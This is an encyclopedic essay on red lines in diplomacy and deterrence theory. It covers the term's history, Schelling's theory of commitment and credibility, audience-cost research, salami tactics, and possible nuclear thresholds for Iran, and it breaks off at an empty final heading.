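# Red Lines in Diplomacy and Deterrence Theory

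## What a red line is and where the term came from

In diplomacy, a red line is a declared limit on another party's conduct, backed by a threat of punishment if that party crosses it. The state that draws the line is the declarer, and the state whose conduct it hopes to limit is the target. Governments have drawn red lines around territory, shipping lanes, stocks of enriched uranium and the use of particular weapons. Red lines are used mainly for deterrence, which means using a threat to keep someone from starting an action. As with other deterrent threats, the main difficulty is that the target knows the declarer may have to go to war to enforce a line that was easy to announce.

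Israel drew a red line in Lebanon in 1976, when Syria was sending forces into the country during its civil war. *Secret Pact?* (1976), in New Zealand's *The Press*, relayed a *Washington Star* story based on information from American officials. Since January, Syria had been consulting Israel through the American embassies in Damascus and Tel Aviv. Israel, Lebanon's southern neighbour, had secretly indicated that it would not invade so long as Syrian forces stayed out of the southern zone.

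This case shows all four parts of a red line. The forbidden act was a Syrian move into the southern zone. The threatened punishment was an Israeli invasion. Syria evidently believed the threat, since it spent three months checking its plans through a third country's diplomats. Israel also assured Syria that staying north would not bring an invasion.

Those who declare red lines talk mostly about the forbidden act and the punishment. Credibility, the theorists' term for the target's estimate of how likely the declarer is to carry out the threat after a violation, is harder to manage because the declarer does not decide it. A strong army raises that estimate only so far, since a state may still prefer not to use its army in a dispute over another state's border.

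Assurance gets the least attention, although a threat cannot work without it. The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard illustration in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also hears "And if you stop I won't," because someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. Similarly, a government that expects an attack whatever it does has a motive to strike first, which is what the threat was supposed to prevent.

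Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, found this failure in the Iraqi government's records. During the 1990s, Saddam Hussein's circle came to think that no amount of cooperation with weapons inspectors would end the economic sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and he chose defiance. Pauly also counted statements in American National Security Strategy documents since 1987 and found, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances. Those documents address voters and allies as well as adversaries, so the ratio may exaggerate the imbalance in private American diplomacy, but it does suggest that officials think about threats before assurances.

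Scholars differ somewhat over what the definition of a red line should include. In 2015, Altman's *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* still described "red line" as a neglected concept. One current definition in nuclear proliferation research is a limit on a state's nuclear capabilities that the state cannot exceed without risking a punitive response. Under this definition, whoever declares the line need not promise a particular punishment, but the target must face a real chance of one.

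*Thin Red Lines* (Guzansky, 2013) starts instead from the defender's interests. Guzansky, a researcher at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, defines a red line as a step the enemy might take that the defender regards as a game changer. The defender may announce the line publicly, pass it through a back channel or convey it by military manoeuvres.

The two definitions usually cover the same cases, but they differ on Israel's warnings to Iran in the decade before 2013. Israeli leaders first drew the line at mastering uranium enrichment technology, then at enriching any uranium, then at running more than a limited number of centrifuges, and they kept moving it as Iran advanced. Israel attached no specific punishment to any of these limits, and Guzansky suspected that it was partly trying to rouse other governments. All of the limits count as red lines if the test is what Israel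 considered a game changer, but some look more like appeals for help if the test is the risk Iran ran by crossing them. The risk-based definition is more useful because it takes the threat into account without assuming that anyone believed it.

### Deterrence and compellence

Schelling used the word "compellence", for want of a better one, for threats that make someone act, stop or undo something. It differs from deterrence first in who has to move. A state that wants to deter prepares its position and waits, like an army dug in behind a minefield, whereas one that wants to compel usually has to start something that will end only when the other side responds. Schelling illustrated this with two drivers. One parks across the road and leaves the other to decide whether to collide. The driver who wants the parked car moved has the harder job, because he must drive so fast that he can no longer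 stop in time, leaving the parked driver the last chance to avoid the crash.

The threat "If you cross the line we shoot" needs no date, because the target sets the date by crossing the line, and the declarer is content to wait forever. A demand to withdraw needs a deadline, or the target can keep putting off compliance. The deadline is hard to choose because it must give the target time to comply without being so distant that the target has no need to.

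Deterrent demands, such as "stop where you are," also tend to be clearer than demands to "go back," which leave open how far. Schelling's example was the Western garrison in West Berlin during the Cold War. The ground those troops would defend was unmistakable. If they had pushed into East Berlin to force the Soviets back, neither side would have known where the advance was supposed to end.

Giving in to compellence is also more humiliating, because everyone can see it. A government that respects a red line can say it never meant to cross it, which spares its pride but makes successful deterrence very hard to prove. In January 2012, after Iranian officials threatened to close the Strait of Hormuz, reports said that the Obama administration had secretly warned Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that disrupting shipping there would cross a red line. Iran left the strait open, and Guzansky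 thought the threat had apparently worked. It may have, but Iran also shipped its own oil through the strait and may never have intended to close it.

Scholars can count how often compellence succeeds, and Pauly cites a finding that the stronger side has achieved its compellent aims only 36 percent of the time. No comparable figure exists for how often red lines hold, because the target of a successful one does nothing and need not explain why.

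Most red lines are deterrent threats, but a violation can turn one into a problem of compellence. Before October 1962, the United States had warned the Soviet Union against installing certain weapons in Cuba. The Soviets installed missiles anyway, and doing nothing would have left them in place, so President Kennedy had to make the Soviets undo something. He imposed a naval blockade, which Schelling admired because it recovered some of the advantages of deterrence. Once the ships were in position, the navy could wait, and Soviet captains had to decide whether to sail on. A state faces a similar difficulty from the outset if it draws a red line around something the target is already doing. For example, "Do not enrich uranium" is a deterrent threat to a country with no centrifuges but a compellent threat to one that is already running them.

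### Casus belli, bottom lines, tripwires and norms

A *casus belli* is an event that a state treats as grounds for war. Guzansky noted that writers on deterrence often use the term interchangeably with "red line", but a state can find grounds for war in an act it never warned against. The United States came close to doing this in Korea in 1950. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, had described a defence perimeter that left South Korea out, and Schelling thought that nobody in May could have confidently predicted what the United States would do if the North invaded. The United States went to war when the North invaded in June. With a red line, a state gives its warning in advance, and the punishment it threatens may be much milder than war, such as economic sanctions.

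Negotiators use "red line" for their bottom line, the worst terms they will accept before walking away. *Rabin Details Israeli Policies, Hits Soviets, Praises U.S*, a report by the Jewish news agency JTA, covers a speech to the Israeli parliament in which prime minister Yitzhak Rabin defined the "Red Line" in Lebanon. In the same speech, he praised American support for Israel's refusal to attend any peace conference in Geneva alongside the Palestine Liberation Organization. Unlike the line in Lebanon, this refusal was a bottom line, since Israel would stay away if the organisation came, and the worst result would be a failed conference.

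Unlike a red line, which is a declaration, a tripwire is a small military force placed so that an attack on it would draw in the state that sent it. The few thousand American troops in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but it would have had to kill them to take the city. A government can draw a red line without a tripwire, but a briefing from NSI (2018), an American research firm, rates clear declarations as much less effective than tripwires at deterring sudden land grabs. It adds that sending troops can itself be a provocation, which is less likely with a declaration alone.

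Norms and treaties forbid many acts without specifying who will punish them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans the use of chemical weapons even in war but does not commit any particular state to strike a violator. President Obama's 2012 warning to Syria added a specific enforcer, the United States, to a prohibition that most governments had already accepted. International law still matters after a state makes such a threat. Robinson, Diehl and Pack (2014), in *Crossing the Red Line*, complained that writers on red lines had paid little or no attention to how international law affects both the threat and the declarer's options once the target has crossed the line.

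### The history of the phrase

A popular story traces the expression to the Red Line Agreement of 1928. British, American and French oil companies wanted to settle their rights in the former Ottoman Empire, and nobody was sure where its borders had run. Calouste Gulbenkian, an Armenian businessman with a share in the venture, supposedly drew the borders on a map in red pencil.

The story that Gulbenkian drew the line in red pencil may well be a legend, and the 1928 Red Line Agreement is in any case an unlikely source of the modern phrase. The line marked the area inside which the partners promised not to seek oil concessions independently of one another. It was not drawn against an adversary and carried no threat of force. Nearly half a century also separates the agreement from clear examples of the diplomatic meaning. "Red line" and "thin red line" both appear in English before the 1970s,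 but with other meanings.

Those examples come from the Middle East. Ben Zimmer, who wrote about word histories for *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted Yigal Allon, Israel's foreign minister, from 1975. Allon credited Washington with drawing a "red line" that every Arab government knew it had to respect: America would not sacrifice Israel to win Arab support. This is nearly the modern meaning, since one government sets a limit that others know and stay behind, but it lacks the punishment for crossing it. An early example in *The New York Times* appears in an April 15, 1976, report that Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, had warned that Syria's actions in Lebanon were testing Israel's patience. The story of the secret consultations between Syria and Israel appeared that same week. An earlier example may yet turn up, since most of the "red lines" in the *Times* are railways or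 hockey markings, which makes the term hard to search for. But the evidence points to talk about Israel's security in the 1970s rather than to oil concessions.

The red line in Lebanon, which helped make the phrase familiar, was rather vague. While Lebanon's new president, Elias Sarkis, was forming a government, Allon said that Syrian forces had not crossed the line. According to JTA's *War and Peace on the See Saw*, he then rephrased this to say that they had not created a situation that would cause Israel to respond. This comes close to defining the line as whatever Israel would respond to.

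A test followed within months. JTA's *State Department Taking Calm View of Syrian Troops in South Lebanon* (1977) described a Syrian armoured battalion at Nabatiyeh, about ten miles from the Israeli border and beyond the line as Israel understood it. American diplomats took the matter up, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* with Allon, the Israeli foreign minister, shows that he later thanked them and offered to reach agreement on where the red line should be. Israel had been relying for about a year on a limit whose location was still open to discussion.

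None of this explains the colour. Wordsworth (2013), in *What, exactly, is a ‘red line’?*, a column in *The Spectator*, mentioned the mark on a gauge that shows an engine's maximum safe speed, a figurative use that the Oxford dictionary also dates to the 1970s. Wordsworth doubted this origin, reasonably enough, since a warning against poison gas forbids an act rather than asking for moderation. World Wide Words (2014), a newsletter on language, suspected that people had confused the gauge with the older idiom of drawing a line. That is a guess, but it accounts for both words.

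The older idiom is associated with a story from around 168 BC, which The Dish's *Where Do Red Lines Come From?* (2013) retold from a *National Geographic* article. A Roman envoy named Popillius ordered the Syrian king Antiochus IV to call off his attack on Alexandria. When Antiochus played for time, Popillius drew a line in the sand around him and demanded an answer before he stepped over it. Antiochus gave way. In Schelling's terms this was compellence, though people often cite it as the first red line. Rome wanted the king to abandon a campaign already under way, and the circle served as the deadline. Syria, by contrast, could satisfy Israel in 1976 by staying where it was.

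The phrase then spread beyond Lebanon. French troops held a "red line" across Chad against Libyan-backed forces in 1983 and 1984, and American officials used the term about North Korea's reactor fuel in 1994. It has since largely displaced "line in the sand". Obama used it about Syria in August 2012, and a month later the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew a red line across a cartoon bomb at the United Nations.

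## Schelling on commitment and credibility

Once a target has crossed a red line, punishing it may hurt the declarer more than doing nothing. The target can see this, and may cross the line because it expects the declarer not to carry out the threat. Schelling worked on this problem in two books.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) used "threat" only for a declaration that one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. Telling a trespasser that you will shoot him is a threat, and he has reason to doubt it, whereas telling him that you will call the police is only a warning, because you would want to call them anyway. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling placed the boundary between threats and warnings, very roughly, at the national border. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would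 defend France.

Seeming reckless can make a doubtful threat believable. Schelling's example was the bomb-making chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, who walks safely past the London police because they believe he would blow himself up along with anyone who tried to arrest him. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev tried something similar in 1959, when he told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically" if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin. Schelling doubted that the United States could rely on seeming reckless, because the Soviets would expect a responsible government to reconsider at the last moment and find a way to give them what Schelling's children called "one more chance."

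A government with a reputation for caution therefore has to change its own situation. It can commit itself either by making a reaction unavoidable or by making inaction worse for itself than reacting.

### Giving up the option to retreat

In Schelling's simplest case, a man wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows this, so the buyer's insistence that he will pay only $16,000 is unconvincing. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. He therefore has a real reason to refuse, and the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

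The bet works only if the seller knows about it and the buyer cannot get out of it. Schelling pointed out that the seller might pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, after which the bargaining would start again. Similarly, a government's promise to an ally binds it less if the ally can be persuaded to waive the promise.

In war, the traditional way to give up the option of retreat is to burn the bridge behind one's own army. An enemy who expects the defenders to retreat may keep advancing, but he may reconsider if they cannot. Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of Nationalist China, committed both himself and his American ally in this way in the 1950s by moving many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island close to the Communist-held mainland. The troops could hardly have evacuated under fire, so they would have had to fight, and the United States would probably have had to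 help them.

Schelling connected this tactic to a legal doctrine called the "last clear chance," which holds responsible the party who could still have prevented an accident after the other no longer could. In a confrontation that neither side wants, the advantage often goes to the side that is already in position and has left the other with the last chance to avoid a collision. Khrushchev supposedly used this over Berlin. When he remarked that the city was not worth a war, someone reminded him that it was not worth one to him either. He replied, "but you are the ones that have to cross a frontier."

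The Western garrison in Berlin, the tripwire described earlier, reversed that advantage for the western half of the city, because Washington could hardly have failed to respond once its soldiers had died there. The American government had reasoned similarly when it asked Congress to let it station divisions in Europe in peacetime. It argued that the troops were there to convince the Soviets that an attack would automatically involve the United States, whatever Americans might prefer when it happened.

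Some governments have tried to bind themselves through orders to their own forces. A Swiss order of April 1940 told every soldier that Switzerland would fight if attacked and that any instruction to the contrary was enemy propaganda. A similar Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order. Schelling thought both measures were probably meant for discipline and morale, but that an enemy who knew of them would have less reason to hope for a quick surrender. He also called such arrangements potentially "quite dangerous," since a government could not call off its army to correct a mistake.

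### Staking a reputation

Governments usually support a red line by staking their honour and diplomatic reputation on a response, rather than by stationing a garrison. They can still back down, but doing so would seriously damage both. Schelling's example was the Formosa resolution of 1955, in which the American Congress backed the defence of Formosa, now usually called Taiwan. Together with a treaty signed at about the same time, the resolution reassured Chiang, but Schelling thought its main audience was in Moscow and Beijing.

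In Schelling's view, the resolution did more than report what the United States already intended. By passing it in public, Congress increased the prestige the United States would lose if it abandoned the island. He paraphrased the message as "In case we were not sufficiently committed to impress you, now we are." When a declared red line works, it works in the same way, by giving the declarer a reason to punish a violation or adding to the reasons it already had.

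Staking its reputation on a red line commits a state less firmly than burning the bridge behind its troops, because the state can still do nothing if the line is crossed. The target has to judge whether the state would really find the embarrassment of backing down worse than a fight.

### A worked example

Some invented figures illustrate how these judgements fit together. Suppose the target gains 10 if it crosses the line unpunished and loses 40 if the declarer punishes it. Staying behind the line is worth 0. If *p* is the chance of punishment, crossing is worth

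10(1 − *p*) − 40*p* = 10 − 50*p*.

This equals zero when *p* is 20 percent, so the threat deters if the target thinks punishment is more likely than that. Schelling derived the general form of this threshold. If the gain is 1 and the loss is *X*, the chance of punishment must exceed 1/(1 + *X*). Here the loss is four times the gain, so the threshold is 1/5, or 20 percent.

Now suppose that the declarer would lose 15 by punishing the target. It will then punish a crossing only if it would lose more than 15 by backing down. The target does not know how much the declarer would lose by backing down, but believes that every amount from 0 to 15 is equally likely. It therefore expects no punishment and crosses the line.

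If the declarer makes a public pledge that adds 6 to its loss from backing down, the range shifts to between 6 and 21. Figures above 15 now make up 40 percent of the range, so the target sees a 40 percent chance of punishment. Crossing is then worth −10 to the target, so it does not cross. The pledge deters the target without making the declarer any stronger or changing what it would lose by punishing.

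The threat deters the target only if complying is worth more than −10. Suppose the target suspects a 30 percent chance of suffering the same punishment even if it complies. Compliance is then worth −12, so the target crosses the line, even though it believes the threat as much as before. With these figures, deterrence works only if the target puts that chance below 25 percent.

Schelling saw a threat fail this way at home. He had vaguely threatened to get angry if one of his children misbehaved, and the threat was having some effect until another child pointed out that "Daddy's mad already." Governments have more trouble than parents showing that they are not already angry, but with a deterrent threat this gets easier over time. Each month that the target stays behind the line and goes unpunished is evidence that the assurance is genuine.

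### The threat that leaves something to chance

In the example, punishment leaves the declarer 15 worse off, and a pledge can plausibly make backing down worse than that. Against a nuclear-armed target, the declarer might lose its cities if it punishes, and no amount of embarrassment from backing down would outweigh that. It is hard to believe that a declarer would deliberately choose nuclear war in response to a minor violation. Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance," in which the declarer does not fully control whether the punishment happens.

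Schelling used the example of two people in a rowing boat. If one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," the other will not believe it. But if the first starts rocking the boat, so that it might tip over whether or not anyone wants it to, the other has a reason to row. In a more elaborate version, a government sets down a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if the wrong combination comes up. Nobody can switch the box off until the other side complies. The threat is credible if the other side believes the box works, even if it doesn't believe the government would ever choose war.

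This differs from a government saying that it "may or may not" respond. If the government will decide after the violation, the target can guess that it will do nothing. The uncertainty has to come from something the declarer does not control, such as a false alarm, a misread manoeuvre or a local commander acting on delegated authority. Schelling also stressed that a government's decision in a crisis may depend on who happens to be present. In *The Art of Commitment* he added that even if Kennedy had promised moderation in October 1962, a single nuclear missile from Cuba exploding in North America might have set off an all-out war.

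Schelling therefore described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper toward the drop, with the two adversaries roped together. Neither knows exactly where they will slip, so each step down adds to their shared danger. People had imagined the brink as the edge of a cliff, where a leader can stand firmly and decide whether to jump.

In this theory, even a small military force can deter a limited war that it might lose. Western troops in Europe might do so because any fighting between the great powers could grow into a general war that neither had chosen. Schelling thought the landing of American troops in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky, since any Soviet move in the region afterwards would have raised the chance of a direct clash.

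A partial risk also reduces the declarer's expected loss if deterrence fails. Suppose, in the worked example, that there is a 10 percent chance the target will cross the line regardless of the threat, perhaps because its leaders have misunderstood it. With a commitment to certain punishment, the declarer's expected loss is 1.5, which is 10 percent of the 15 it would lose in a clash. A threat that carries a 25 percent risk of the same clash would still deter a target that understood it, but would reduce the expected loss to less than 0.4.

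The drawback is that the declarer has to create the danger before it knows whether the target will give way. An accident may happen in the meantime, and a stubborn target may wait to see who backs down first. The theory is also hard to check against history. Schelling observed that surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. Similarly, a crisis that ended peacefully may have been very dangerous or hardly dangerous at all.

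### Why commitments depend on one another

Schelling argued that much of what a state loses by backing down from a red line lies outside the immediate dispute. He wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that the United States had to react in one place so that the Soviets would believe it would react in another. He imagined the United States letting the Soviets have California and then attacking them in full force when they reached for Texas. He joked that the Soviets "could sue for breach of promise," because the Americans had effectively told them that Texas was available.

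He found an ancient case of this in the Roman historian Livy. Rome had failed to defend its ally Saguntum, a Spanish town that Hannibal then destroyed. When Roman envoys later asked another Spanish people, the Volciani, to join them against Carthage, an elder advised them to look for allies among people who had never heard of Saguntum.

If commitments are linked in this way, a government can be obliged to fight for places it does not want. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, argued in 1958 that the United States must not leave Quemoy under duress, although it had no vital interest in the island. Schelling suspected that nearly everyone in Washington would have been relieved if an earthquake had sunk it. Dulles could not simply have announced that Quemoy no longer mattered. A commitment that a government could cancel with a statement would have been worthless to begin with,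 and cancelling it would have cast doubt on the others.

Schelling warned governments against staking their reputations on everything they care about. Passing a Formosa resolution for every small territory that Congress wanted the Soviets to leave alone would "cheapen the currency," he argued, because a country can be exceptionally concerned about only so many things. This warning is in slight tension with the rest of his argument. Each additional line puts more of the declarer's reputation at risk, which ought to make it fight harder, but also makes its claim of exceptional concern less plausible. Schelling gave no rule for how many lines are too many. He also inferred from the American response to China's 1962 attack on India that some commitments exist without any declaration, so a government may have more commitments than it has announced.

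All of this assumes that adversaries judge a government's resolve in one dispute by its behaviour in others. Schelling argued for that assumption mostly with examples, and later scholars have disputed it.

### Audience costs

Backing down can also hurt a government politically at home. Schelling noticed that union leaders sometimes stir up their members before a wage negotiation so that the leaders cannot accept a low offer, and he thought democratic governments could use public opinion in the same way. The political scientist James Fearon turned this idea into a formal model in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994).

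In the model, two leaders face each other in a public crisis, and each can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down suffers audience costs, a political penalty that grows as the confrontation goes on. A leader who means to give way therefore has a reason to do it early, and one who keeps escalating shows that he probably cares about the issue. A leader who would have conceded at the start may also come to prefer fighting, because the penalty for conceding has grown too large. In the worked example, this happens when a public pledge pushes the cost of backing down above 15.

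Snyder and Borghard (2011) set out the model's predictions in *The Cost of Empty Threats*. Democracies should win more of their crises, because their voters can remove a leader who bluffs. They should also make fewer half-hearted probes. But if both leaders lock themselves in before either understands how determined the other is, they may fight a war that neither initially wanted.

The model assumes that voters punish empty threats, but it is not obvious why they should, since backing down is the right decision if a war would have been a mistake. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, proposed that citizens want to punish policies they would have rejected if they had known what their leader knew, but have to learn about those policies from politicians with motives of their own and from media that may be biased. On this account, the cost of backing down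 depends partly on how the opposition and the press present it.

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) tested the assumption directly with survey experiments. American respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some were told that the president stayed out, and others that he threatened to use force but didn't. The invasion succeeded in both versions, so any difference in approval came from the broken threat. Roughly half of those who read about the empty threat disapproved of the president, compared with about a third of those who read that he stayed out. The penalty appeared across a wide range of conditions and grew with the level of escalation.

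The experiment shows that a leader can lose support by failing to carry out a threat, but not that he would lose enough to make him fight, which is what the target needs to know. Trager and a co-author made this criticism in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* and ran two large survey experiments that measured presidential approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war. Comparing backing down with war is more useful because a president who would lose support by backing down might lose more if he fought and troops died.

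Snyder and Borghard doubted that the mechanism mattered much outside surveys. They found hardly any sign of it in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Iran hostage crisis and the Cuban missile crisis, partly because leaders seldom make threats clear enough for anyone to hold them to. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no leader who had created a new commitment by making a threat. Leaders preferred to warn of "grave consequences" and keep their options open. If they had to retreat, they could say that the other side's action was not quite what they had warned against, or that a boycott counted as a response.

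Snyder and Borghard also argued that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches the leader's earlier statements. They found no case of a dovish public punishing a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Where audience costs did play a secondary part, the public was already hawkish and would probably have resented a soft policy anyway. Hawkish voters may also think the country's honour is at stake in a challenge their leader has never mentioned. Even when audience costs are real, the authoritarian governments that democracies threaten may not understand them, in which case they add nothing to the threat's credibility.

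This is strong evidence against the claim that audience costs decide most crises, but weaker evidence that they do not exist. Leaders who fear the costs will avoid threats they might have to abandon, so historians will rarely see anyone incur them. Kurizaki and Whang (2015), in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, tried to address this problem with a statistical model of crisis decisions that estimates the costs leaders avoided as well as those they incurred. They found audience costs under several types of government, with larger ones for democratic leaders, and concluded that the costs can be high enough to make war preferable to concessions. The result depends on how well their model describes how leaders choose. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, describe continuing disputes over whether leaders incur these costs when they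 back down and how to measure them.

The surveys and the case histories can be reconciled because they covered different situations. Tomz's respondents heard about a leader who made a plain threat and then failed to act, with no excuses, whereas the leaders Snyder and Borghard studied had deliberately left themselves excuses. A president who publicly names a forbidden act and promises a military response has given up some of those excuses, and should expect a greater penalty for doing nothing than one who warned of grave consequences.

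## Bright lines and deliberate ambiguity

Even a target that believes a threat may look for ways to advance without triggering it. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling illustrates this with a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his bare feet in, since he is not yet "in" the water. If his parents accept that, he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. He wades, then goes a little deeper, arguing that it averages out because he keeps going back and forth. Before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

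Strategists use the term "salami tactics" for an advance in steps too small for any one of them to trigger the threatened response. The advancing government can also pretend that a step was a mistake. It can send a patrol across the border, say the soldiers were lost if they meet resistance, and make the patrols regular if nobody objects. The defender cannot punish every crossing because, as Schelling noted, no country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over the line.

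The paper *Salami Tactics* traces the term to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi in the late 1940s and uses game theory to work out when a state should let a small advance go. It should do so if it would lose more by retaliating than it expects to save, including what it would otherwise lose to later advances.

The invented figures from the previous section, where the declarer lost 15 by punishing the target, can illustrate this. Suppose the target can take ten slices, the declarer loses 2 with each, and punishing the first would reverse it and prevent the rest. No single slice is worth a clash, but the declarer would lose 20 if the target took all ten. If the declarer sees a 50 percent chance that the other nine will follow the first, it expects to lose 2 + 0.5 × 18 = 11 by doing nothing, so it does nothing. At 80 percent, the expected loss is 16.4, which is more than 15, so it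 should respond at once.

A state being deterred gains by making each small advance look like its final one. Hitler justified annexing Austria by appealing to national self-determination, a principle that other governments accepted and that seemed to limit his claims to places where Germans lived.

### Four weaknesses

Altman argued that states in a crisis spend much of their effort looking for gaps in each other's red lines. They use these gaps to make gains by *fait accompli*, changing the situation first and leaving the other side to decide whether to fight over it. In his theory, a red line is especially open to this if it is arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete.

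Nothing sets an arbitrary line apart from other points nearby. In 1984 President Reagan warned Pakistan's ruler, Zia ul-Haq, not to enrich uranium beyond 5 percent. Power stations generally use fuel below that level, and bombs usually need about 90 percent. The limit was exact, but 6 percent is not obviously more dangerous than 5, and a government that tolerates 6 will struggle to explain why it objects to 7. Pakistan passed the limit within a few years, but Washington wanted its help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan and did not cut off aid until 1990.

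A line is imprecise if the two sides can read it differently. Israel had promised not to be the first country to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. When American officials asked in 1968 what this meant, Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador in Washington, suggested that a weapon nobody had tested or announced had not been introduced, which would let Israel build bombs without breaking its promise.

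Reagan's limit was also hard to verify, because no international inspectors had access to Pakistan's enrichment plant. If the declarer cannot monitor a line, the target can cross it in secret. The target also has less assurance that complying will spare it from punishment, since a suspicious declarer may punish it anyway.

When a red line is incomplete, the other side can get the same result another way. In 1945, French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any effort to dislodge them as a hostile act. *The Art of Commitment* recounts that President Truman stopped issuing supplies to the French army until it withdrew. This put pressure on the French, who depended on those supplies, without sending in troops they could fire on.

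Some statistical evidence supports the theory. Altman found that in two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918, the state targeted a grey area, either an island lying awkwardly between two countries or an ambiguous stretch of border. That figure alone cannot show how much vagueness raises the risk, because it leaves out the grey areas that nobody tried to take. It is also rare for a state to take land from another bit by bit, and Germany in the 1930s is one of only a few cases since 1918.

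### Where to draw a line for Iran

Governments worried about Iran could forbid it to test a nuclear weapon, to assemble one, or to enrich uranium to 90 percent. Each of these red lines has at least one of the four weaknesses.

A nuclear test is the easiest red line to recognise. In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) examined the case for using it, drawing largely on the political scientist Jacques Hymans. States have regularly announced their nuclear weapons with a test, and a test shows whether the device works. An earlier line, such as possessing fissile material, can catch countries that mean no harm, like Japan, which has a stockpile but has not decided to build a bomb. It may even encourage them to build one, since others already presume them guilty.

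Critics of drawing a red line at a nuclear test reply that Israel acquired its arsenal without an acknowledged test, and that India described its 1974 explosion as peaceful and met a fairly mild reaction. Lebovic thought Iran was unlikely to copy either, because it tested its missiles repeatedly and would want to advertise a bomb, and because few would believe that a country with so many missiles had peaceful purposes. Critics also worry that a state could move quickly from a test to weapons it might hide or use, though Lebovic expected a long period of trial and error first. Even so, a government that waits for a test has to threaten a country that may have a second bomb, which makes the threat harder to believe.

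Obama's line was that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon. This was closer to what other governments feared, but Iran could assemble a bomb in a small, hidden workshop, and those governments might find out too late. Netanyahu wanted to stop Iran before it had the capability to build one. His cartoon bomb showed how easily a precise-looking line can confuse people, since its "90%" meant progress towards a bomb but viewers could take it for a level of enrichment.

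A 90 percent limit on uranium enrichment is less arbitrary than a 5 percent limit because people already associate 90 percent with weapons. But most of the work of enrichment is done before uranium reaches that level. Iran began enriching to 60 percent in 2021, and going from 60 to 90 percent takes comparatively little effort.

Israel and the United States attacked Iran without waiting for it to cross any of these three lines. Israel struck Iranian nuclear and military sites in June 2025, and American forces joined in. On 28 February 2026, during negotiations over the nuclear programme, the two countries attacked again and killed Khamenei, starting a war that several ceasefires have failed to end. Their stated reasons ranged from preventing an Iranian bomb to changing the regime. A government under attack has much less to lose by crossing another red line, and Iran responded by blocking the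 Strait of Hormuz, which the Obama administration had reportedly warned it in 2012 not to do.

The strikes also made any new limit harder to verify. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Iran had not let UN nuclear inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025. The attacks that month destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. Iran has also never let inspectors into another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that it declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* (Stephen N R) reported that Iran has raised the prospect of enriching to 90 percent. An American or Israeli red line at that level would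 be exact, but neither government could count on inspectors to report when Iran had crossed it.

### A bright line that nobody drew

A bright line is a threshold so clear that both sides can tell whether someone has crossed it. Perhaps the most important one in modern war, between nuclear and conventional weapons, developed largely through custom. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) pointed out that this line does not depend on destructive power. By the end of the 1950s, engineers could make nuclear weapons with smaller blasts than the largest conventional bombs. Governments still treated even these small weapons as different, and expected other governments to do the same.

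Some American leaders disliked the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. In 1953 Dulles told the National Security Council that the United States should break down this "false distinction". Two years later, during a crisis over Quemoy, Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else."

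Opponents of using small nuclear weapons argued that the only natural place to draw the line was at no nuclear use at all. If an army may use a small nuclear weapon, there is no obvious reason to forbid a slightly larger one. This was the main objection to the neutron bomb, which would have killed people with radiation while doing comparatively little damage to buildings. Because it seemed less terrible, governments would be more tempted to use it, and using it would blur the boundary for other nuclear weapons. Schelling thought this argument valid, though perhaps not decisive. Similar reasoning counted against using nuclear explosions to dig canals.

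The line against using nuclear weapons grew stronger the longer it held. In 1964 President Johnson spoke of "19 peril-filled years" in which no nation had used the bomb against another, and said that using it now would be a political decision of the highest order. Schelling took this to mean that each year without nuclear war had added to a tradition worth protecting. He admitted that nobody knows what would have happened if a president had broken that tradition in Korea or Vietnam. Another nuclear attack might have renewed the horror of Hiroshima, or it might have made the weapons seem useful.

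Other boundaries work in a similar way. During the Korean War, the United States did not bomb air bases in China, and Chinese aircraft landed in North Korea before attacking American targets so that their raids would start from there. Neither side needed a signed agreement to observe these limits. A government that places a red line on a boundary its adversary already recognises has less to explain than one that has to invent a numerical threshold.

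### Vague about what?

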